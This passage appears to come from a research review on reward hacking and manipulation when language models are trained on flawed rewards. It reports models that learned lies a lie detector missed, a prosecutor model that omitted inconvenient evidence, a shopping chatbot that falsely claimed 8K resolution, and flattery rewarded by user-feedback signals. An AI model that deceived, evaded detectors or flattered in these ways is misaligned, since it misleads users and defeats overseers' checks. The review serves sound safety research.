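A human check gives some reassurance. Doctoral students reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games, some of them played by penalised prosecutors, and agreed with 95%. But they started from the model's answers, which may have made them more likely to agree. Thirty games are also too few to rule out a trick that works only occasionally.

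The penalty also misses harms that aren't on its list of 11 misaligned tactics. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a penalised 4B model argued from real evidence and raised the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.82 in two arguments, but it left out testimony from one defendant's wife that she had carried the bag into her own room. Omitting inconvenient evidence isn't on the list, and the prosecutor's prompt includes an instruction to reveal evidence strategically.

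Appeals to guilt, fear or anger are also listed as acceptable, as is priming, the use of small cues to influence people, often without their noticing. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, include exploiting mental shortcuts and biases in their definition of manipulation. Applying Wei and colleagues' penalty to social media posts could reduce lies without reducing outrage.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between the harm in the process of manipulation and the harm in its outcome. Counting manipulative tactics measures only the process, which did not reliably predict the outcome in their experiments.

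### How good the detector has to be

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) measured what happens when a lie detector misses some lies. The detector looks for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. Their models answered questions about information in the prompt. For example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either admits or denies that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

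A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, an average lie earns

2 × (1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Lying should therefore stop increasing the average reward once the detector catches a third of the lies, but in practice the detector had to be much better than that. When it caught less than about 70% of the lies in the training data, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers, because they had learned to write the kinds of lies that the detector missed. In one comparison, a model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied 93% of the time, while one trained with a detector that caught 95% lied 8% of the time.

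The training method mattered too. With DPO, the rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model learned from a fixed set of answers and could not try out new lies. Wei and colleagues used GRPO, which makes a weak judge more dangerous.

Cundy and Gleave found that a more accurate reward model generally led to more lying at a given detection rate, since it reproduced the preference for undetected lies more faithfully. They saw no clear trend with policy size across 1B, 3B and 8B parameters. Larger models could lie less because detectors tend to work better on them, or more because they may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected.

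### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty lowers a model's reward as it moves away from its starting point, so it can be applied without a judge of harm. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty brought lying close to zero, while weak ones led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

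A KL penalty offers protection here because the starting model was fairly honest. It would also preserve any bad habits the starting model had. Llama, for example, was already inventing numbers in some of its social media posts before El and Zou trained it.

The penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the earlier invented example, 2% of posts are toxic and toxicity adds one point to a post's score. Doubling the penalty weight from 1 to 2 lowers the final toxic share from 5.3% to 3.3%. If other qualities, such as wit and clarity, also spread the scores by one point, the doubling halves the gain from them too. A developer who uses the penalty to make a model much safer therefore has to give up much of the improvement.

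*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do without correcting the reward. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a KL penalty only stopped a policy earlier on the same curve. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors still learned to fabricate under a KL penalty, but its weight was 0.01 throughout, and the team did not report trying a stronger one.

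Other limits may work better than a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that steers training towards models whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. This method consistently did better than a KL penalty, especially with weak reward models. With the strongest reward model, keeping the KL penalty but regularly updating the model it measures distance from gave the best results. The comparison measured performance, but not whether the models became more toxic or manipulative.

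Companies themselves benefit from limiting divergence with a KL penalty, since it helps keep text readable. At one very low penalty weight, Cundy and Gleave's model started every answer with the same stock phrases. But recent large training runs for reasoning have succeeded without any KL penalty, so a developer in a hurry may think it slows progress. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the penalties they used would be practical for the most advanced models.

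### Judging advice by its results

Developers can also change what the reward measures. A shopper who rates a chatbot right after a conversation is partly rating how good they expect the product to be, and the chatbot can inflate that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model simulate the outcome of the purchase before collecting the rating. The simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so overpromising no longer raises the rating.

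Liang and colleagues studied chatbots that advised shoppers who couldn't see all of a product's features. They scored each decision by its real value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the average value fell below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

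Two versions of Llama-3-8B were then tested on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
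| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

For this kind of task, at least, the honest chatbot's immediate ratings were only 0.05 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and it was much better liked later. A shop would lose some sales when its chatbot admitted that no television met the customer's needs, but it would also handle fewer returns, so it has a reason to adopt the method.

This approach suits shopping because a simulator can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution. The long-term effect of reading a populist speech is much harder to simulate. The method also uses ratings only from the user, so it can't protect anyone else. If users still enjoy an insulting post a week later, delayed ratings will reward it even if it harmed the person it insulted.

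### Quality scores and considered preferences

Social media companies have tested signals other than engagement for longer, though to rank posts rather than to train models to write them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence from a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Most platforms use quality scores as well as predicted engagement, and participants generally believed that many of these scores help keep users over the long term.

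Measures that reduce side effects often lower engagement before they raise it. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or like tabloids, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook tested the reverse by removing some quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, from one group's rankings. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

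Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short at YouTube would probably have shown only the initial loss and missed the later gain. A platform that expects to keep its users for years has reason to wait for that gain, and pressure from advertisers and regulators may give it more reason. A political campaign has no such reason because it ends on election day.

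Platforms can also survey people about individual posts. Five of the seven already did this, and trained models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported that these predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, so a language model trained on them would have plenty of errors to exploit. Still, in a 15-day test at Facebook, ranking political posts partly by whether people would call them worth their time cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was associated with users staying longer, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

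Surveys won't remove every kind of hostility, since the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study still valued posts that attacked the other side. One alternative is to reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, so that a post can't win with the votes of only one camp. An internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be more respectful. But when Stray and colleagues replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to like, people spent significantly less time on X, and the fall in hostility between the parties was not statistically significant.

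Another of their feeds promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. It reduced hostility between the parties by 0.042 standard deviations, and people did not rate their experience significantly lower. Promoting constructive posts alone had no statistically significant effect on hostility, although the difference between the two feeds could be due to chance. A developer training a model to write posts might need to penalise abuse as well as reward good qualities.

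Training a model on a signal that predicts whether users will return can still encourage flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when people will give a chatbot's reply a "Love" reaction. These reactions were associated with users coming back over the long term, and the predicted and actual reaction rates had a correlation of 0.95 across ten past updates. The researchers warn that the reward captures mainly positive tone, and recommend using it only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.
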